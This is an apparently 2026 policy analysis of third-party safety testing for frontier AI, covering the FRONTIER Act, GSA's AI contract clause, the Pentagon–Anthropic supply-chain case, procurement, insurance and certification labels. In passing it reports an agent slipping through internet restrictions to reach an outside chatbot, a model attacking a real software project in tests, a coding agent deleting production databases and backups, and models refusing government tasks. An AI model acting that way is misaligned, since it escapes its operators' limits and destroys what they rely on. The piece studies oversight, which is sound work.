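Amuse on X makes the common argument that audits favour incumbents, drawing on a 2025 study by Joshua Levine for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Compliance is largely a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take up about 0.3% of a $10 billion three-year AI budget but 3% of a $1 billion one. The larger company can also keep a scarce assessor on retainer and withstand a delay that could use up a smaller company's money.

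The argument is sound in general, but the FRONTIER Act's thresholds address most of it. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who backs the bill, said it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". A rough estimate supports his claim. The companies below are guesses based on public information about their size, because developers don't publish spending in the form the bill uses.

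| Tier | Companies probably in it | Outside checks required |
|---|---|---|
| Very large frontier developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; also Microsoft and Amazon if they have trained a model above the computing threshold | Yearly audit and a licensed verifier |
| Large frontier developer | A few well-funded developers with products on sale, perhaps including Mistral of France | Yearly audit |
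| Other frontier developer | New laboratories that have trained a very large model but earn little | None |
| Not covered | Nearly all startups, and most companies that build on other firms' models | None |

The largest developers are fairly certain to qualify. The threshold is $10 billion, and Anthropic's plans for its stock market listing show $518 billion in projected spending, according to a headline in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, so xAI would probably be judged together with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Large Chinese developers that sell to Americans could also qualify, but American officials would have trouble making them cooperate.

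Few small firms would reach even the bottom tier. Training a model with 10^26 operations on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is around $140 million, so the hypothetical 12-engineer lab described by Amuse on X would need very rich backers. The cost will fall as chips improve, but the under secretary could then raise the threshold. Until the threshold rises, a small lab that crossed it would have to submit some reports but would not need an audit.

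The bill could be read to cover more companies. It counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), so a startup that downloads and fine-tunes a very large model might qualify as a frontier developer, even though its own training cost very little. The sponsors clearly don't intend that, and one added sentence could rule it out.

Emergency orders are the greater danger to a small frontier developer, because they apply to every tier. Amuse on X argues that a small company ordered to stop may lose its investors and engineers before it wins a hearing. Even the 45 days of a provisional order could ruin a company with one product. But before issuing an order, the Secretary would need to believe that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company's small size would be an odd reason to let it release such a model.

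### Smaller firms in the same queue

A firm below the legal thresholds will still need an assessment to make a sale if business customers begin to ask every vendor for one like those the largest developers must have. By then, the largest developers will have booked the best assessors. Suppose licensed verifiers could complete 20 assessments a year and the law required 14. That would leave six a year for everyone else, and assessing 30 smaller firms would take five years.

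There is little sign yet of such demand for tests of catastrophic risk. If it comes, it won't depend on a mandate, since supporters of voluntary testing hope buyers will apply this pressure. Smaller firms would then face the same shortage of testers. A mandate could worsen the shortage by giving the largest developers a legal reason to book first. It could also give investors the confidence to fund new testing firms, since demand would no longer depend on whether developers chose to buy tests.

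Most smaller vendors would also need a different test. A company that builds its software on OpenAI's model can point to OpenAI's assessment for weapons knowledge, so it would only have to show that its own product is reliable. Firms like Vals AI do this testing, and the number of such firms can grow faster than the number of biosecurity specialists.

Amuse on X suggests some sensible protections. Assessors would publish their waiting times, new assessors could qualify with different methods, and developers could take valid evidence from one assessor to another instead of starting again. Letting developers transfer evidence would also make it easier to switch to a lenient assessor, so the new assessor should have to see any unfavourable findings from the old one. CNBC reports that California created its own framework for verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors in September,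 which may help smaller firms find an auditor.

### Testing during training

Some evaluators think just before release is the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face hack is a good example. If outside evaluators worked with the developer during training, they would know the model well when it was finished, and most of the wait at release would disappear.

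In its progress report, METR similarly considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than an assessment of one model when it goes on sale. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports follow roughly the same approach.

A regular assessment would not replace a check on the finished model. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in the two areas that led OpenAI to cancel it, and a company-wide report from the previous spring could not have shown that. But a check for regressions can be short if the testers have already run their tests on earlier versions.

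Required testing would move some of the delay into training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions, and later resumed with the models' internet access cut off. Altman described the company's approach in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) as "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Outside testers who found such a gap earlier might bring the pause forward, but fixing it before an agent got through would probably take less time than investigating afterwards.

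Staffing is the harder problem, because testers who follow a model through training can't move on after two weeks. METR has six people with employee-level access at Anthropic. Providing six at each of six developers would take 36 people, and METR has a staff of fewer than 50.

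## Testing in government purchasing

The federal government can ask for tests without a new law by setting conditions on the AI it buys. A vendor that changes its product to win federal contracts will often sell the changed product to everyone else too, since maintaining two versions costs money. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, oversees more than $116 billion in products and services, so many vendors have a reason to accept its terms.

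This influence has limits. Suppose a developer earns 1,000 from private customers and 50 from the government. If the government requires an outside test that costs 10, the developer will pay for it and can then show the result to its private customers at no extra cost. If the government instead requires a change that would drive away private customers worth 80, the developer won't make it for everyone. It might build a separate government version if that costs less than 50, or otherwise give up the government's business. A condition therefore spreads most easily when other customers welcome it or don't mind it, which is probably true of outside testing.

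GSA's terms can also apply outside federal agencies. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that in August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of ready-made contracts that state and local governments can also use.

### The partnership between GSA and CAISI

In March 2026 GSA announced that CAISI would help it evaluate AI before agencies use it. CAISI supplies software tools and advice on method, which GSA uses to assess advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The work supports USAi, GSA's secure AI platform for federal employees. The two agencies also promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could apply to their own tools.

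The stated aim is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Part of the expected gain comes from agencies sharing the work of testing. If 20 agencies each spent three weeks working out how to test the same chatbot, they would use 60 weeks of staff time. A common method that took ten weeks to write and one week for each agency to apply would use 30 weeks.

CAISI looks mainly for national security dangers under its agreements with developers. Its partnership with GSA covers more ordinary questions, such as whether a model can do an agency's paperwork, which are closer to what a purchasing officer needs to know. But the announcement sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to use the checklists or reject a model that does badly.

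It also gave no timetable or targets. It is still unclear whether any agency has adopted AI sooner because of the partnership, and CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research makes this harder for outsiders to judge.

### What the contract clause asks of vendors

GSA can impose obligations on vendors more directly through its contracts. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause (552.239-7001) for all its AI purchases. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a vendor to disclose every AI system it used within 30 days of winning a contract. On request, the vendor would have had to supply documents such as system cards, along with its methods of testing for political bias and the model's known limitations. It would have had 72 hours to report a security incident and seven days to report a change that materially weakened the model's safety guardrails.

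The draft would also have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. This is sensible because the agency could keep using the old model while it tested the new one.

Vendors objected most to other parts of the draft. It banned AI components that foreign entities made or controlled. Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, said this would be hard to apply to a typical system, which might have a model from an American company, training data labelled in Kenya and chips made in Taiwan. The firm also said that a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance, even though their only agreement might be a standard online form that the company could not negotiate.

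The draft would also have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned the model from refusing requests on the basis of its vendor's own policies. Baker Botts pointed out that this ban could conflict with the draft's requirement for truthful answers, since developers often make a model refuse in areas where it is unreliable. The ban could also have put vendors in breach of European rules that require safeguards.

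GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes of the contract and the model's commercially available features. That wording seems to leave room for a model's usual refusals, which are part of the commercial product. Vendors could also withhold trade secrets, and the government had to give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract over bias.

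CGP (2026), a contractors' coalition, still objected, telling GSA that the draft departed from common commercial practice and worked against the administration's aim of promoting commercial AI adoption. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause has applied to new solicitations since 19 October.

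| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | When a large language model will process government data, with exceptions | When a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must "maximize" their use of American-run models | Similar preference, with some relief for fully open models |
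| Accuracy and bias | Commercial efforts to keep the system truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | A similar duty, without the March draft's reference to diversity programmes | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor need not pass the foreign-control terms on to a model's makers if they publish its architecture, weights, code and data. Publishing only the weights is not enough, which probably excludes most of the Chinese models that American companies have adopted.

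Vendors must still give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, and must report a breach of the clause or an incident affecting government data within 72 hours, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause also keeps the seven-day notice for weakened guardrails. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that vendors must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. They must also let officials see a summary of the steps the system recorded while working.

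### Whether the clause requires an outside safety test

None of the three versions appears to require third-party safety testing. The government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors" of its choosing, but it doesn't have to run any. Any tests it ran would still be independent of the developer, and under the March draft they would have covered the system as federal staff use it, including its safeguards.

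The March draft also let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Baker Botts objected that the government could suspend a model before the vendor had seen the results or had any way to challenge the method.

The clause gives outside assessors a small role. A contractor must check that its subcontractors can handle government data properly, and Legal 500 notes that existing audits or certifications can serve as evidence. The clause also generally limits government data to agreed premises or to cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, a federal programme that relies on accredited private assessors. These checks concern data security, so a model running on an authorised service could still help someone plan a cyberattack.

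FedRAMP also gives some idea of how a federal testing requirement might affect the market. In 2025 the process was often lengthy, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the wait by selling through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms. The standard influenced how vendors sold their products, but it also gave business to large companies that had already been through the process.

If GSA added a safety test to the clause, the requirement could have more force than the White House accord, which has no penalties. Baker Botts warns that a false statement of compliance could expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets employees who know of a breach sue on the government's behalf. That risk would make contractors careful about what they claim, but it might also drive some away, because they often cannot check what their AI suppliers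 tell them.

### OpenAI's purchasing condition

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, proposes a much stronger condition. Agencies could not run frontier systems on government computers and devices unless the systems had undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". They also could not buy products that relied on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover each system as deployed, including its safeguards.

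Elsewhere, the blueprint would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Under this condition, the developer still couldn't sell the model for sensitive federal work until somebody evaluated it. But OpenAI's wording requires only that a system has undergone an evaluation and doesn't mention passing one, so an agency could apparently buy a model that had done badly.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls the condition "very reasonable at face-value". She considers it one of the blueprint's more enforceable ideas because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority. But she objects that it relies on agreed tests for agencies to recognise and certified assessors to run them, neither of which exists. She also warns that the condition could amount to telling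 the government to buy from a short list of established companies.

OpenAI would probably be on that list. If agencies recognised only CAISI's evaluations, the five developers with CAISI agreements would start well ahead of the others, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in its proposal. Khan also worries about CAISI designing its methods with the companies it evaluates, because the resulting tests could carry the government's authority while mostly reflecting the industry's preferences.

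The missing test methods are a strong reason not to impose the whole condition at once, but a weaker reason not to start with hacking. UK AISI's Zero Energy test, published six months after the blueprint, clearly separated stronger models from weaker ones. An agency could require a comparable test for sensitive systems now and add other dangers as methods improved. Purchasing rules suit this approach because they can be revised quickly. GSA went through three versions of its clause in less than seven months. But officials can also drop a rule as quickly as they adopt it. A deviation lasts only until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the permanent regulations (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

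### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic has a CAISI agreement, but doing well on every CAISI test would not guarantee that it keeps federal business. It had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products.

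GSA also removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The March draft clause came out the same week as the designation, and Baker Botts saw the clause as an attempt to make the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" a standard term for every AI vendor. GSA narrowed that term in June, but the designation remained.

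The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about depending on a model whose supplier could decide which lawful operations it would support, and might change its mind during an operation. The Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another company. The designation went further by also putting pressure on contractors to drop Anthropic.

Anthropic's challenges had mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's version for government customers, after deployment. The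 majority still found it sufficient grounds that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

No test result was at issue, and one probably would not have helped. Developers train their own models, and most can update them, so a clean evaluation would not have removed the power that troubled the court. Testing could address a narrower concern by confirming that the government is using the version it accepted. GSA's 30-day notice of model changes serves a similar purpose.

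The case makes it riskier for other developers to insist on a safety limit, because contractors now have a reason to prefer models whose makers have no dispute with the Pentagon. Government purchasing could spread safety testing through the same contractors and suppliers, but in this case it discouraged a developer's restrictions on dangerous uses. Anthropic did not give way, which suggests that even a very large customer cannot always dictate terms to a developer with plenty of private business.

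Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Meanwhile, contractors that use Claude in federal work risk breaching their contracts or having to replace it at short notice.

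## How companies decide whether to deploy a model

Private companies can ask for outside tests without waiting for a federal clause. A purchase at a large company usually goes through a business case, a vendor questionnaire, security and legal review, a trial, a contract and an insurance check. At several of these stages, buyers want an outsider to vouch for the vendor, but they seldom seem to ask for a safety test of the model.

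Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions and issue refunds, and expects to save $2 million over the life of the contract. At this first stage the discussion is about money. Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, blames failed pilots on "unclear business value, escalating cost, and inadequate risk controls" in ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026). Only the last concerns safety, and it refers to the buyer's own controls.

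IT leaders often make the decision. Schellman (2026), the certification firm, surveyed 525 professionals at American companies with at least 500 employees, and 42% said the chief information officer or head of IT was mainly responsible for AI purchases. Only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks of AI supplied by other companies. An executive drawing up a shortlist might read about an outside test in a developer's system card, but nothing at this stage normally requires outside testing.

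### The vendor questionnaire

Microsoft buys AI as well as selling it. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) says every supplier in the programme must confirm each year that it meets the company's data protection requirements. Until a supplier does so, Microsoft's purchasing tools will not process new orders for the work the programme covers.

A supplier of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a large language model, must also either hire an independent assessor to check its compliance with the AI section of the requirements or submit a certificate under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI work. For the security section, Microsoft may accept a SOC 2 report. The guide does not require outside testing of the model's behavior.

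The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, although Microsoft sets the qualifications and keeps a list of preferred firms. The assessor's letter cannot contain any reservations, so the supplier has to fix every problem before sending it. Microsoft gets the fixes but doesn't necessarily learn what was wrong, which would be useful to know about a supplier it plans to keep.

Smaller vendors describe similar demands. Synthesia sells software that makes videos with AI avatars. In the opinion article *Audits, not essays*, its head of corporate affairs, Voica, writes that an airline or food company evaluating Synthesia wants to see the vendor's controls, how they fit the buyer's own policies, and proof that somebody has audited them. The buyer does not want to know Synthesia's position on artificial general intelligence.

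### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certify

The security reviewers read the documents that support the questionnaire answers. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines controls such as limits on who can open customer records and methods for detecting a break-in. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Anthropic makes both types of report available to business customers, along with certificates for ISO 42001 and ISO 27001, the latter of which concerns information security.

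Microsoft describes ISO 42001 as a set of requirements for running and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An auditor assessing the retailer's vendor might check that the vendor has a procedure for recording wrong refunds, has named someone to review them, and carries out the reviews. The vendor could pass whether its agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong or one in 20.

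The certificate also doesn't help companies choose between the two best-known developers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold one, and that both certificates cover model development as well as products. Anthropic already held its certificate, issued by Schellman, in 2025, the year before Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's tests. The attack doesn't necessarily mean that Schellman made a mistake.

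Process checks still have some value, because a vendor that records and reviews its errors will probably find a fault sooner than one that doesn't. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits of a provider's governance from audits of a system's properties, and argue that assessors should do both because each gives incomplete evidence. They tried their combined method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-aid tool at a public agency, and found problems specific to each. They did not try to establish that better processes cause better results, which they say would take long studies across many fields.

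Vendors say that certification speeds up sales. Synthesia obtained its ISO 42001 certificate in 2024. Voica says it was the first generative AI company to do so, and he credits the certificate with "a significant speed up of procurement cycles". Before that, the company's lawyers and security staff spent months answering each customer's questions. Voica has an interest in saying this and gives no figures. Buyers may also have become quicker for other reasons, such as growing used to AI products.

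The claim is still plausible, since one certificate can replace many custom questions. But a faster purchase is a better one only if the certificate covers what the buyer would have asked. It covers most questions about governance and record-keeping, but not those about the model's behaviour. Synthesia has also been tested more directly, by letting NIST staff attack its safeguards after state actors used its software to make disinformation in 2022. Voica mentions this testing as a way to reduce misuse, and credits the ISO certificate with speeding up sales.

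Legal reviewers then check the rules for the buyer's own industry. Banks have the most experience with this, because their regulators have long expected them to validate a model before relying on it. In April 2026, the OCC, which supervises national banks, and two other regulators revised that guidance and excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a credit-scoring formula but not a chatbot. A bank could still ask for an outside test of a chatbot, and it remains responsible for the risk.

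### The trial

The retailer next tries the agent on its own past refund requests. Such testing can take longer than building the agent. Insight Enterprises, an IT services company, built an agent for its website in three weeks and then spent three months vetting it, according to TechTarget's *IT leaders share enterprise AI change management tips*. The software company 6sense tests each new agent in seven areas, and the agent must pass some of the tests outright, according to IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*. Both companies describe testing by their own staff.

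In-house trials cover the buyer's own work, which outside safety tests mostly leave out, but they are much worse at finding rare failures. Even if the retailer's agent handles 1,000 trial requests without a serious error, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 serious errors at a million requests a year. Staff also tend to test an agent by behaving like reasonable customers rather than like fraudsters. An outside specialist in tricking models would probably add more here than at any other stage.

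### When a test result changes the decision

Suppose the trial goes well, but the retailer still thinks there is a 12% chance that a serious failure, such as a leak of customer records, will cost it $20 million during the contract. The expected loss is 12% of $20 million, or $2.4 million, which is more than the $2 million gain, so the retailer declines. It would deploy the agent if the chance of failure were below 10%.

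Suppose an independent tester has a test that passes 95% of sound models and fails 60% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 120 would be bad and 880 sound. The test would pass 48 of the bad ones and 836 of the sound ones, so about 5.4% of the models that passed would be bad. After a pass, the retailer's expected loss falls to about $1.1 million, and it deploys the model.

A weaker test that caught only 20% of bad models would let 96 of them pass, and the risk after a pass would be about 10.3%. The expected loss would be just over $2 million, so the retailer would still decline. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 23% of bad models for a pass to change the retailer's decision.

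Another company initially estimates the risk at 5%. It expects to lose $1 million and gain $2 million, so it deploys without testing. If it ran the stronger test, a pass would lower its estimate to about 2.2% and it would still deploy, while a failure would raise the estimate to about 39% and it would not deploy.

The same test could therefore increase adoption at the hesitant retailer and reduce it at the confident company. Before seeing the result, the retailer should be willing to pay up to about $800,000 for the test, because it would probably lead to a profitable deployment. The confident company should be willing to pay about $450,000, because the test would occasionally prevent a disaster.

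Some buyers do resemble the retailer. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Tim Chang, an executive at the security company Thales, said that when customers ask how to secure agents, sometimes "there is no answer yet, and they don't deploy". Chang sells security products, but he is describing lost sales, which vendors don't usually advertise.

A buyer needs to know what share of models with its particular problem the test catches. A pass on a pathogen test, for example, should leave the retailer's 12% unchanged. Testers can rarely supply the catch rate, because measuring it requires many models already known to have or lack the problem. A buyer who assumes that a pass is strong evidence will deploy too often.

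### Who pays for a failure

The calculations above assume that the retailer bears the whole $20 million loss, and its contract with the developer is unlikely to reduce that by much. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic and others have comparable terms. Under such terms, a retailer that pays $600,000 a year could recover at most 3% of its loss.

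The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers promise to cover customers against infringement claims. Big companies said they accepted terms on AI that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because only a handful of firms sell frontier models. In principle, a buyer could require a third-party test in the contract or, as GSA now does, ask for notice before the model changes, but buyers with so little bargaining power may have to accept the standard terms.

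Insurance might cover the rest. Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may still cover losses it causes. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) warns that this can change whenever a company renews its policy. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording (and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO 42001), introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, form CG 40 47, a general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*.

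By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites reporting that state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. An exclusion proposed by W.R. Berkley would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to trigger it.

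A filing permits an insurer to exclude AI, but many insurers may not do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Cyber insurers have moved the other way and begun to offer cover for AI, though often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. If the retailer's agent paid out a million wrong refunds under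 its own login, the insurer might reasonably argue that nobody had broken in.

### Insurance that depends on a test

Insurers exclude AI from coverage partly because they can't see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. An outside test could provide some of this information, and a few specialist insurers already require one. Third-party tests affect the price most clearly at the insurance stage of a purchase.

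Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees on a target accuracy with the customer for a particular AI system and pays up to $50 million if the system falls short. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, also offers policies of up to $50 million. Auditors try to make a customer's agent leak data or invent facts, and Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass could get better terms, much as cars with airbags do. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to qualify for AIUC's insurance. ElevenLabs is promoting its own product, and the number of tests does not show how hard they were.

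An insurer that accepted the 12% estimate in the retailer's calculation would have to charge at least $2.4 million to cover a $20 million loss, which is more than the agent saves. If a test lowered the estimate to 5.4%, the premium could fall to about $1.1 million plus the insurer's costs and profit, and the retailer might deploy the agent without anyone on its staff reading the test report.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Lenient tests would sell more certificates, at least at first. The vendor being certified also picks the auditor who reviews its paperwork. However, whoever backs the policies has to pay when a certified agent fails, which a tester hired directly by a developer does not. How much this helps depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear.

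Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it in 2025 and concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, while setting shallow security requirements and enforcing them inconsistently. CSIS accepts this and blames insurers' inability to look inside their customers' systems. It proposes that governments license independent verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would, but for the everyday AI risks that insurers need to price. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model too.

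Even with better testing, insurers would have another problem, because thousands of their customers may depend on the same model. If 1,000 retailers each had $20 million of cover and one flaw led them all to claim in full, insurers would owe $20 billion. A test that halved the chance of such a flaw would halve the average loss, but insurers would still need $20 billion if it happened. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for these losses, similar to the one for terrorism.

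David Sacks has suggested that insurance could help enforce the White House accord, since an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give directors a reason to fix the problem, but possibly also a reason to prefer that staff not report it in writing.

### Updates after launch

Once the agent is running, the retailer has to keep checking it, because the product it tested may change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks". Even without changing the model itself, the developer might relax a filter, send some requests to a cheaper model or give the agent a new tool, any of which could make a failure more likely. Most outside assessments cover a single point in time, so Brundage and colleagues want assessors to state the conditions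 under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told IT Brew that companies replacing a model cannot assume the new one will respond to the same prompt in the same way, even if it comes from the same provider. A pricing agent might cut a price and sell 10,000 items before anyone notices.

Playtech.ro's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un* (in Romanian) reports on an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people working on AI projects at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their organisations had replaced the model inside a working AI system. Of those, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra technical work, and 45% got worse performance, had to rebuild part of the application or went back to the old model. Companies still have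 good reasons to switch, such as lower prices. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the version it replaced.

The usual advice is to test again when a model changes, as the headline *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) suggests. 6sense keeps its tests and reruns them whenever it changes models. Its product chief, Kimberly Bloomston, says this turns the swap "from a leap of faith into a regression test". An outside test is harder to repeat because someone has to book and pay the tester each time. A company that changes models may also have to tell its insurer, since Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose.

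A small doubt about an update can cancel the benefit of passing an earlier test. The retailer deployed its agent because passing the test had lowered its estimate of the risk to 5.4%. If it then thinks there is a 5% chance that an update has introduced a new serious fault, that estimate rises to about 10.2%, and it should pause the agent or test it again.

The retailer could also reduce the cost of a failure. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne recommends limiting what an agent can do and keeping a record of its actions. If the retailer capped the agent's refunds and let it open only one customer's record at a time, a serious failure might cost $10 million instead of $20 million. Even at the original 12% risk, the expected loss would be $1.2 million, and the retailer could deploy the agent without an outside test.

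## Whether testing changes how much companies use AI

No published study appears to measure whether outside safety testing of frontier models leads companies to use more AI. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to have this effect but do not measure it.

The effect of testing on how much companies use AI would be hard to isolate. Every customer can read a system card on the day it appears, which leaves no comparison group. Developers also tend to publish test results when they launch a better or cheaper model, so higher sales afterwards might have nothing to do with the tests. A cloud provider could get a clearer answer by sending a plain summary of the third-party tests to a random half of its customers and comparing how much each half used the model over the next six months. No provider has published results from such an experiment.

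The remaining evidence is indirect. Randomised experiments can show that a label caused a change, but in most of them members of the public answered questions about imaginary products. Surveys of the executives who buy AI mostly record opinions, and their sponsors often sell remedies for the problems the surveys report.

### Labels and the public

The best experimental evidence that certification increases use comes from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). Its largest experiment had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each imagined using a fictional AI system that either screened job applications or recommended music. Some saw a label and read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. This group rated their intention to use the system at 4.04 out of 7 on average, compared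 with 3.40 for people who saw no label.

The effect was moderate, roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and moved the average person from mildly unwilling to neutral (4 is the middle of the scale). Participants did not have to use or pay for anything.

The researchers told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label". This may have put people off, so some of the gap could be a penalty for lacking a label. Two earlier experiments by the same team found larger effects, of 1.1 points with 128 people and more than 2 points with 232. But the team recruited those participants through social media and personal messages, and nearly half were students, so the later result is a better guide.

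Labels also lowered ratings of products without one. After rating a labelled system, participants gave an unlabelled one 3.03, while people who had seen no label gave it 3.32. If buyers are considering ten systems, and each labelled one gains 0.64 points while each unlabelled one loses 0.29, average willingness rises by about 0.18 points when five have labels but falls by about 0.10 when only two do. Ratings of two imaginary systems are weak evidence about a whole market, but the pattern fits the hope that tested developers will win business from untested ones. It gives less support to the hope that total use will grow.

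*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people about the Swiss Digital Trust Label, a real mark that depends on an outside audit, and also found that a label raised trust and willingness to use AI. The effect was stronger for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and loan approval than for music and route planning. De Almeida's team found no such difference between hiring and music. The Swiss survey asked the same people about AI with and without the label, so participants could probably guess what the researchers were looking for.

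Before the survey, Scharowski's team interviewed 12 people, who thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but was less able to ease doubts about how well a system performed. A company choosing an AI agent to issue refunds cares a great deal about performance.

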